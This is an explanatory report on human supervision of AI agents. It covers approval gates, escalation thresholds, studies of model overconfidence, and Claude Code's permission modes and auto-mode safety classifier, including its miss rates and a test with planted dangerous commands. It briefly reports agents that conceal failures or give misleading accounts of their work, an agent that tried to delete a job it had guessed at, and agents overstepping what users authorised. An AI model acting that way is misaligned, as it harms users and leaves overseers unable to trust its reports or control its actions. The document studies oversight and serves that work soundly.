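# Human supervision of automated agents: how work is divided, what it saves and who is accountable

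## Agents, supervisors and the ways of dividing work between them

In human supervision of automated systems, a machine does most of a task while a person approves, watches, corrects or takes over part of it. Much of the theory comes from cockpits, power stations, chemical plants and remote-controlled submarines. Supervision became an issue for office software in the 2020s with the arrival of agents. These programs carry out a task in several steps and act on their surroundings, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces an answer. The person in charge of an agent is its supervisor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the supervisor's work into monitoring what the system does and intervening when necessary.

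An imaginary company receives 500 invoices a month and uses an agent to pay them. The agent opens each e-mail, reads the amount and the bank account, looks for a matching order and sends the money. An accounts clerk supervises it. The company instructs the agent to pay matching invoices below €1,000 by itself and to involve the clerk in the rest. This instruction is an allocation rule, which determines which steps or cases the system handles and which go to a person. For a matching invoice of €4,000, the agent prepares the payment, then stops until the clerk allows or refuses it. This stop is called an approval gate. Sometimes two orders fit the same invoice, and the agent hands the case to the clerk with a question. This is called an escalation, or "deferral" in some research papers.

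Suppose that 20 wrong payments reach the clerk in a year and she stops 15 of them. Her catch rate, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops, is 75 per cent. This slightly overstates the share of all wrong payments that are stopped, because a wrong payment of €900 never reaches her. The provider is the organisation that built the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that put it to use, here the company with the invoices.

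### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

With the €4,000 invoice, the clerk is a human in the loop, because no money moves until she acts. The agent could instead queue every payment and send the batch at five o'clock, while the clerk watches a screen with a cancel button. She would then be a human on the loop, because the system would proceed by itself but she could step in. Under the current arrangement she is neither for the small invoices, which the agent pays unsupervised.

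People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, so Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test. The test is, in effect, what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no result, the person is in the loop. If it still produces a result, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop. Someone whose signature is mandatory is therefore in the loop even if they sign mechanically, because the label describes their causal role, not how much attention they pay.

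Baum and Laux also use "on the loop" more broadly than most people would. They include the manager who reads the payment log every Friday and adjusts the agent's settings, and the manager who sets the €1,000 limit beforehand and revises it as results come in. Neither can stop a particular payment, but both influence later ones. So whether the small invoices are "unsupervised" depends on whether the word refers to each payment or to the whole process, and a company that calls its agent supervised may mean only the process.

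### Levels and stages of automation

The habit of grading these arrangements goes back to underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it. Fully autonomous machines for such work did not exist, so they looked for ways to get some of the benefit by giving the computer part of the job under a person's supervision. Their table of levels ran to three pages. Most readers know the ten-line version that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce, and which looks like this with the invoice agent filled in:

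| Level | What the computer does | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk does everything |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists every way to handle the invoice |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Lists "pay now" and "query the amount" |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends "pay now" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Pays after the clerk's click |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto | Pays at five o'clock unless she cancels |
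| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays and sends her a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Pays and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Pays and reports what it selects |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Pays, with no channel to the clerk |

Baum and Laux point out that the move from level 5 to level 6, one of nine steps on the scale, changes human control from a gate, where the agent waits for approval, to a switch, where it acts unless someone stops it. If the clerk goes home early, the suppliers wait for payment at level 5, while at level 6 the agent pays every invoice, including forgeries.

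Sheridan and Verplank meant their levels to describe "a single elemental decisive step", according to the original title cited by Johnson and colleagues, but later researchers applied them to whole jobs and teams. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took them. Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels even form an order. Software that lists options for a clerk can determine much of the choice by leaving some out, even though listing seems a lower level of automation than choosing. Any machine is also "fully autonomous" if one defines its task narrowly enough. In a 2020 paper on the STS Roundtable site, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to using a single dimension, on which more automation always means less human control.

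Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a partial fix in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The invoice agent might do all of the reading and matching, recommend a decision, and send the payment only after the clerk approves it. A single number for that agent would leave out most of what matters about it. They also warned that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace them.

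### Four allocation rules

The oldest rule for allocating work, and the easiest to explain to staff, is to divide it by stage, so that the software gathers and analyses information and a person decides. Its weakness is that whoever prepares the material shapes the decision, and people who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to agree with it. Johnson and colleagues saw the same weakness in the levels.

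A company can instead divide work by the risk of the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, because nobody can approve every step of a long chain. It asks agent developers to use performance data to decide when approval requirements can be relaxed, and leaves deployers to choose the kinds of oversight that suit their setting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study with interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, found that in practice they grant permissions by rules of thumb about scope, risk, familiarity and how well the task suits the agent. They do not fully assess what the agent is about to do, partly because they cannot see it.

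Risk rules also apply to one action at a time. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a "secretary agent" that handles dozens of e-mails an hour, whose replies each matter little but can together do serious damage. A supplier who overcharges by €40 every week would stay under the invoice agent's limit for years.

The allocation can also follow a score. The agent, or a separate program, estimates how likely it is to be right, or how likely an invoice is to be fraudulent, and sends the doubtful cases to the clerk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide for builders, combines a score with two risk conditions. The agent escalates if

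p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B,

where p is the estimated probability of success, τ (tau) is the confidence threshold and B is the most the agent may spend alone. With τ at 0.95 and B at €1,000, a €300 invoice with p = 0.90 goes to the clerk because of the doubt, and a €4,000 invoice with p = 0.99 goes to her because of the money.

The guide, however, counts purchases among the irreversible actions. If the company treats payments in the same way, the middle condition sends all 500 invoices to the clerk and the other two have no effect. To save any of her time, the company has to decide that it can accept losing small sums, a business judgement that no formula supplies. The score helps only if it is lower for the cases that the agent gets wrong, but a good forgery matches an order perfectly and gets a high p.

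Under the last rule, the agent asks for help on its own initiative when it notices during a task that an instruction is unclear or a step has failed. This can catch problems that nobody foresaw when setting the thresholds. But it also lets the agent choose what its supervisor sees, and agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their work or write reports that conceal failures. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge set the conditions for escalation in advance, including tripwires and uncertainty thresholds, and revise them after inspecting what happened. Most real systems mix the four rules. The invoice agent already uses three: it has a money limit, divides the larger cases by stage, and asks questions when two orders fit.

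### Why supervising is hard

All four rules assume that people can do something useful with what is passed to them. The classic reason to doubt this comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an article about the control rooms of industrial plants by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The article starts with designers who think human operators are unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often the hardest, and the designers give little thought to how the operator will manage them.

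Operators who supervise an automated process get worse at controlling it by hand, because manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while novices overshoot and correct. An expert who has spent a year watching a screen may perform like a novice when he takes over, and he takes over when something has gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. He also lacks current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to step in within seconds has no time to do this.

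Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Vigilance experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear by what standard he should judge them. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator.

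Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the clerk. She based it on other people's studies of industrial plants and cockpits, where seconds can count, and she grants that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An invoice can wait a few hours. The loss of practice does carry over, and it is worse for a new clerk, who has never matched invoices by hand and has no earlier skill to rely on.

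The clerk also has a problem of her own, the volume of requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users face so many requests for permission that they stop reading them. They add that the user of an agent has to get her own work done with the system while guarding against it. The paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents consists of users' own reports, but their account fits what Bainbridge would have predicted.

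Researchers distinguish three failures that look alike. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong, as when a clerk approves a payment although her screen shows an unfamiliar account number. Complacency sets in earlier. The agent has been right for months, so the clerk no longer opens the invoice and never sees the evidence. The third failure is the loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what it means. The clerk has lost it when she no longer knows which suppliers changed banks this month or what the agent did about it. These failures need different remedies. A louder warning may help against bias but does little for someone who has lost situation awareness. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, states in a design standard that users cannot sustain awareness of a system passively and should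 have meaningful tasks at every level of automation.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose a forged invoice for €8,000 arrives, the agent matches it to a real order, the clerk clicks "allow", and the money is lost. The question "Who was responsible?" can mean at least three things.

Causal responsibility concerns what made a difference to the outcome. The agent's matching and the clerk's click both did, and perhaps so did the provider's choice to leave out a check on changed bank details. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and it need not fall on whoever caused the outcome. Suppose instead that the payment goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk cancels it, and she doesn't. On Baum and Laux's definitions, her inaction makes no causal difference, because the payment would have gone out without her. Her manager will still want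 an explanation, because it was her job to watch the payments.

Baum and colleagues go further in their paper on the secretary agent. They argue that, morally, whoever sets an agent's instructions has a duty to set them well and must answer afterwards for what the agent did, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. They also address the objection that this makes luck matter too much, because two managers may write identical instructions and only one of them may meet a forger.

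Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm or accept a penalty, and it depends on statutes and contracts. The deployer can be liable even when every employee followed the rules, and part of the liability can pass to the provider. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, also require that people be able to oversee certain systems.

Problems arise when people are held accountable for outcomes they had little power over. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a study of pilot control, warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors whom society still holds responsible for the result. According to Gaube and colleagues, a supervisor needs the right information, the ability to notice and interpret it, and the authority, skill and practical means to act. A clerk with twenty seconds per invoice and no record of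 old account numbers does not meet the first two conditions, whatever her job description says. Adding a second supervisor may not help. When Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the checking to the other.

Three questions apply to any division of work between an agent and a supervisor, whether the agent pays invoices or drives a car. Which decisions go to a person, and under what rule? How much does the arrangement gain in time or safety, after subtracting the hours spent on checking and the errors that go uncaught? When something goes wrong, who is accountable, and could that person have prevented it?

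## An experiment on when an agent should hand a decision to a person

The invoice agent escalated whenever its estimated chance of being right fell below 0.95, a threshold the company had picked rather than calculated. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows how to calculate such a threshold and tests when language models, the software inside most current agents, escalate. Each model had its own pattern of escalating, which neither its size nor its maker predicted.

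### Calculating the threshold

Suppose that a review by the clerk costs c_l (l for labour), that a wrong payment costs c_w, and that the agent is right with probability p. If the agent escalates, the company pays c_l whatever happens. If the agent acts alone, the company loses c_w with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating is cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w.

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives

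p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a review costs €5 and a wrong payment costs €100, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. An invoice with p = 0.90 has an expected loss of €10, which justifies a €5 review. An invoice with p = 0.97 has an expected loss of €3, so the agent should pay the invoice without a review. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold drops to 0.75.

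The rule requires the agent's confidence to be calibrated, meaning that when it gives itself a 90 per cent chance of being right, it is right 90 per cent of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the company wants a threshold of 0.95, an agent that overstates its chances by 0.10 in effect applies one of 0.85. It will pay an invoice whose true p is 0.87, accepting an expected loss of €13 to save €5. An agent that understates its chances sends the clerk invoices she doesn't need to see.

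The idea long predates language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a doubtful item, which became known as the reject option. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) took the person into account with "learning to defer", in which a system learns when to hand over a decision from an expert's actual decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proposed a training objective for this that leads, with enough data, to the best combination of predictor and handover rule.

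### Eight models and their thresholds

The experiment used records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender approved an application, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set, dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, served as a robustness check. A loan prediction counted as right if it matched the lender's decision, even if the lender chose badly.

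Each trial had two turns. The model first received a case and usually a hint, for example that the lender had approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made its prediction. It then saw its own prediction and chose between implementing it and escalating. The hint let the researchers vary p and measure how escalation changed. They normally ran 250 cases per condition, fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates, and used the line to estimate the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

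| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half its cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A value over 100 per cent means that the fitted line never falls to one half, so the model would escalate most cases even with a hint that was always right. The formula can also be used in reverse to find the costs that a threshold would suit. The threshold of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini suits a company for which an error costs about twice as much as a review, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano suits one for which an error costs about eleven times as much.

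The basic prompt did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds in the table is wrong in itself. The danger is that nobody chose them. A company that swapped GPT-5-nano for GPT-5-mini could see its clerk's queue shrink drastically without changing any other setting. The values are approximate, because several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, which a straight line does not show.

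To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and found which hinted accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. This implied accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averaged by model, it ranged from 76 to 97 per cent, while actual accuracy ranged from 75 to 80 per cent. GPT-5-mini's average implied accuracy of 80 per cent was close to its actual 78 only because its errors cancelled out. Its implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

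This way of measuring confidence is indirect. A model whose training made it cautious about lending decisions would escalate many of them and so appear unsure of its predictions even when it was confident. Something similar may have happened with the moral dilemmas, where the models escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of cases and the accuracy hint made little difference.

### Telling a model the costs, or training it

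The simplest remedy is to state in the prompt how bad each outcome is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its confidence is below 75 per cent. They then counted how often each model made the choice this threshold implied. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose only from 62.0 to 63.9 per cent. Longer reasoning without this information gave 61.9 per cent, but the two together gave 78.8 per cent. GPT-5-mini started at 64.7 per cent and reached 75.8 with the information, 73.2 with longer reasoning and 87.1 with both. The reasoning runs had only 50 cases per condition.

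Training worked far better, as long as the model was given the hint. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and checked whether the result exceeded 1. The model then chose correctly in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, including on the film task, which was not in its training data. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84 per cent on the two tasks the researchers checked, and to between 48 and 68 per cent when the cost ratio was four. The model had made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and done the arithmetic correctly, so someone still has to supply the real figure.

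The experiment also differs from real work because it gave every model an explicit choice between implementing and escalating, whereas a working agent has to raise the matter itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten newer models 48 scenarios, each in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file. In the other, it had to carry out the task with tools and could stop to ask the user. All ten asked less often when carrying out the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 per cent of cases when judging and 4.2 per cent when acting. The cause of the drop is unclear, because the acting version also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. Even so, a company that tests its agent by asking it about hypothetical actions will probably overestimate how often the agent checks with the user.

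Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, studied questions that only come up partway through a job. They took 300 programming and database tasks, removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. Given all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1 per cent of the programming tasks within three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask, it solved 9.4 per cent, the best result of the four models. On the database tasks, its score fell from 90.7 to 39.3 per cent. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever pass by guessing, so these figures describe specifications with serious gaps, not the average assignment. A smaller model trained with rewards for well-aimed questions asked better ones and finished more tasks.

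The most encouraging evidence is for written rules. When Pochampally gave three of the models a policy from which the right decision followed, they acted or asked correctly in 97.3 to 100 per cent of cases, averaged over the two kinds of case. "Ask before any payment above €1,000" is a rule of this kind, whereas an agent can follow "Ask when p is below 0.95" only as well as it can estimate p.

### Whether an agent's confidence can be trusted

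The eight models in the main experiment are less capable than the best models of late 2026, but later models still overstate their chances of being right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band. On the ordinary version of the test, its answers in that band had an average confidence of 98.5 per cent, but only 83 per cent were right. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. An invoice agent with GPT-5.6 Sol's figures and a threshold of 0.95 would send the clerk almost nothing, even though at 83 per cent accuracy a €5 review would be worth paying for on the average invoice. The size of the problem varies a great deal by model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.07 for GPT-5 and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

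Longer tasks produce larger gaps between predicted and actual success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks and asked a second copy of the same model how likely each finished patch was to work. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77 per cent, but only 22 per cent of the patches worked. Telling the second copy to look for bugs before answering reduced the share of failed patches it rated at 70 per cent or more from 72 to 45 per cent across the three models in the study.

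A company can partly correct this overconfidence by recording an agent's stated confidence and actual results, then using that record to adjust later confidence scores. Kaddour and colleagues found that such a correction cut the calibration error for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. But a correction cannot improve the ranking of cases, and the ranking was poor. A patch that worked scored higher than one that failed only 58 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. After correction, nearly every patch would have a score close to the average success rate of 35 per cent, so a threshold would send almost all of them to a person or almost none.

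The reverse combination also occurs. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving. For the 87 problems that proved usable, its estimated chance of success averaged 61.7 per cent, but it solved nine. Some of that gap comes from the selection, because picking the problems it rated highest also favours those it overrated. Still, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 per cent or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Scores like these are useless as values of p but quite good for deciding which cases a person should look at first. Swedish breast screening, discussed later, uses a score to decide how many radiologists examine an image.

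### A reviewer who makes mistakes

So far the clerk has been infallible. Let a be the probability that she decides an escalated case correctly, and suppose her mistakes cost as much as the agent's. Escalating now costs c_l + (1 − a) × c_w, her time plus the chance that she gets it wrong. The agent should escalate when

c_l + (1 − a) × c_w < (1 − p) × c_w,

which simplifies to

p < a − c_l / c_w.

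In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same expression for a model that hands over to a stronger model, and adds a term for handovers partway through a task. Work that the first model has not yet done still costs money, so the threshold is higher early in the task.

With the same costs of €5 for a review and €100 for an error, the threshold is 0.95 for a perfect reviewer and 0.85 for one who is right 90 per cent of the time. For the invoice with p = 0.90, the expected loss is €10 if the agent pays it alone. If the fallible clerk reviews it, the company spends €5 on her time and still expects to lose €10, for a total of €15.

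This formula suits a reviewer who decides each case afresh, with the same accuracy whatever the agent proposes. A clerk who checks the agent's proposal is easier to describe by her catch rate, k. If she never blocks a good payment, a review saves k × (1 − p) × c_w, and the threshold becomes 1 − c_l / (k × c_w). With the clerk's earlier catch rate of 75 per cent, the threshold is about 0.93. At k = 0.10 it falls to 0.50, and if she approves everything, no value of p justifies asking her. The calculation should therefore include catch rates measured on real approvers, such as those for coding agents in the next section.

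Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, simulated reviewers who sometimes make mistakes. Their classifier uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River will exceed 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. On its own, the classifier was right on 92.7 per cent of days. An escalation policy designed for a perfect reviewer sent 44 per cent of days to review. Overall accuracy rose to 93.6 per cent when the reviewer was right 95 per cent of the time, but fell to 91.3 per cent, lower than with no review, when the reviewer was right 90 per cent of the time.

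A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time lowers overall accuracy because the classifier was already right on 93.05 per cent of the days it escalated. The drop is about three points on those days, which made up 44 per cent of the total, or 1.3 points overall. The escalated days were no harder than the rest because the policy minimised losses, counting a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as a review and a false alarm as three times as bad. It therefore escalated a "safe" forecast once the risk of error reached 1 per cent, but a "too warm" forecast only at 33 per cent. An invoice agent would also need two thresholds, since paying a forger costs more than keeping an honest supplier waiting.

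Accuracy counts a missed warm day and a false alarm equally, so lower accuracy does not necessarily mean a worse outcome here. With a perfect reviewer, the policy's daily loss was equivalent to 0.567 reviews, 78 per cent less than the unadjusted classifier's. Making the classifier predict warm days more readily, with no reviewer involved, reduced the loss to 0.596, so almost all of the benefit came from a better default. Chow's old rule, which uses only the classifier's own confidence, did better than either, at 0.416.

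It did worse on unfamiliar data. At ten other river stations, the classifier was wrong on 34 to 83 per cent of days, and Chow's rule escalated only 8 to 36 per cent of them. A separate check on whether the data resembled the training data flagged every day, which is safe but leaves all the work to people. The reviewers were also simulated and erred at random, whereas real reviewers presumably err more on hard cases, which are the ones a good escalation rule sends them.

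### Queues and limited time

When review is expensive, the confidence threshold below which an agent should hand a decision to a person can be low. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied content moderation, the screening of posts and videos for harmful material, and set the cost of a review at 64 per cent of the cost of an error. With a perfect reviewer, a person should then see a post only if the model's probability of being right is below 0.36. They combined several signs of the model's uncertainty into one score, which cut escalations from GPT-4o mini on a text test to 148, from 331 with the best single sign. They report that the cost fell from $132 to $38, but this overstates the saving because their formula leaves a caught error out of the losses and then credits it again as a gain. Their totals imply that about 100 of the 148 reviews caught an error,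 barely more than the 64 per cent at which reviewing pays for itself. If each caught error is counted only once, the system costs only a few dollars less than the $127 cost of never escalating, though the better score did avoid many unnecessary reviews.

A fixed c_l also leaves out the queue. If the clerk has 30 invoices waiting, one more delays every invoice that arrives after it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) replace c_l with M, the full cost of one more escalation, including the delay it causes later. The threshold becomes 1 − M / c_w. In their tests an error cost 1, a review 0.25 and each waiting case 0.03 per round. Without a queue the threshold would be 0.75. With one case arriving each round and experts who cleared a case in 35 per cent of rounds, the threshold could not exceed about 0.69, and it fell as the backlog grew. Once eight cases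 were waiting, the system could not escalate at all.

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. For fallible experts, the same comparison of costs gives a − M / c_w. Either way, the agent may send a doubtful invoice to the clerk on a quiet Monday but pay the same invoice unchecked on a busy Friday. This policy costs the least on average, but it will be hard to defend to whoever has to explain a loss on an unchecked invoice.

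Some employers fix the reviewer's share of the work in advance, say at 10 per cent of cases. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that the best policy then puts a "shadow price" on her time, set just high enough to keep her within her share. She gets the cases where she improves most on the agent, which may not be those where the agent is least sure. Suppose she has time for one of two invoices. On the first, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of being right and she has a 65 per cent chance. On the second, the agent has an 80 per cent chance and she has a 99 per cent chance. A plain confidence threshold would give her the first invoice, where she adds 5 percentage points, instead of the second, where she would add 19.

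Her accuracy also changes over the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers who improve as they get used to the work and then decline as they tire. Each escalation therefore affects how well she handles later ones, and a rule that treats each case separately doesn't account for this.

The company also has to estimate p and a, and escalation distorts the evidence. In the set-up of Saketos and colleagues, the system learns whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it. If it overestimates its accuracy on some class of cases, it stops escalating them and never receives the corrections that would show its mistake. They therefore use a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. For the invoice agent, the clerk should at first see many invoices that turn out not to need her.

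## Claude Code: approving each command or letting a classifier decide

A company that wants to use these formulas needs to know its reviewers' catch rate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid for a study that measured this rate among people supervising its coding agent, Claude Code. An article published in August 2026 reported that these people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. It also announced that a second AI model would, by default, review commands in the programmer's place.

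Claude Code works on a programmer's computer. When asked to fix a bug, it reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests, and may install software or send the new code to a shared server. It does much of this through shell commands, typed instructions to the operating system that can also delete files, expose passwords or shut down servers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that these effects may not appear in the resulting code. A programmer who checks all of the agent's code can therefore still miss damage the agent did while writing it.

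### Manual approval, rules and auto mode

Until August 2026, most people started in what Anthropic's documentation calls manual mode. The agent can read the project's files without asking, but it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The programmer then allows the action once, allows that kind of action from then on, or refuses. This is an approval gate like the clerk's, but it may come up hundreds of times a day.

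Claude Code stores standing permissions as rules in a settings file. An "allow" rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, an "ask" rule forces a prompt, and a "deny" rule blocks the command in every mode. An allow rule can be narrow, covering only the command that runs the project's tests, or broad, covering any command that starts Python. Because a Python program can do almost anything, the broad rule comes close to removing the approval step.

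A programmer can also turn off the permission checks by running Claude Code in bypass mode, which keeps only a few safeguards, such as a prompt before it deletes the user's home folder. Anthropic tells people to use this mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container without internet access, where the agent cannot damage the machine it runs on.

Auto mode is meant for people who would otherwise bypass the checks. Claude Code first applies the programmer's own rules, but suspends those broad enough to let any code run. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can inspect and undo later. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action before it happens.

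The classifier has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have been someone else's. Auto mode should block the deletion because the user had asked to cancel a job but the agent guessed which one.

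To make these judgements, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, because an attacker might have planted instructions there. As a result, if the user never mentioned a particular job number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

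In the version that Anthropic first described, a quick pass errs towards blocking, and a slower pass reconsiders whatever the quick one flagged. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the slower pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some proposed changes, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

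After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. This escalation rule is based on a count of failures, whereas the rules in the previous section used the estimated chance of a failure. While auto mode is running, a programmer who watches the screen is on the loop, but one who is away is neither in nor on it.

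On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and small-team subscriptions. The documentation from that November lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Organisations can turn it off.

### How people answer the prompts

Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot show that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

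The comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can draw up a plan for a whole task and ask for approval before it changes anything, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans. Evidently they are willing to refuse when they are asked rarely and have an opinion on the question. But a programmer may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39 per cent, like the 3 per cent, does not measure how often users catch dangerous steps. Anthropic reports no test in which someone hid a dangerous step in a plan.

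Settings files are better evidence of impatience, because they record what people did to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allowed any command and another 43 per cent whose rules were practically equivalent, like the Python rule above. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. A large share of users were therefore already letting many commands run without any review, so for them auto mode did not replace careful manual approval of every command.

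Their impatience is understandable, and fatigue is only part of the reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, traced 105 of 290 reports partly to user review. In 80 of them the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative. Prompts show the command, but the user has to work out its effects. Permission to run a short setup script covers everything in it, so even a well-rested user has no basis for a decision without opening the script.

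### The test with planted commands

Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by showing them commands known to be dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no harm. The classifier then judged the same 1,053 commands.

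The testers blocked 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
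| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could stop it, they would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier did alone. This would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent but brought back all the prompts.

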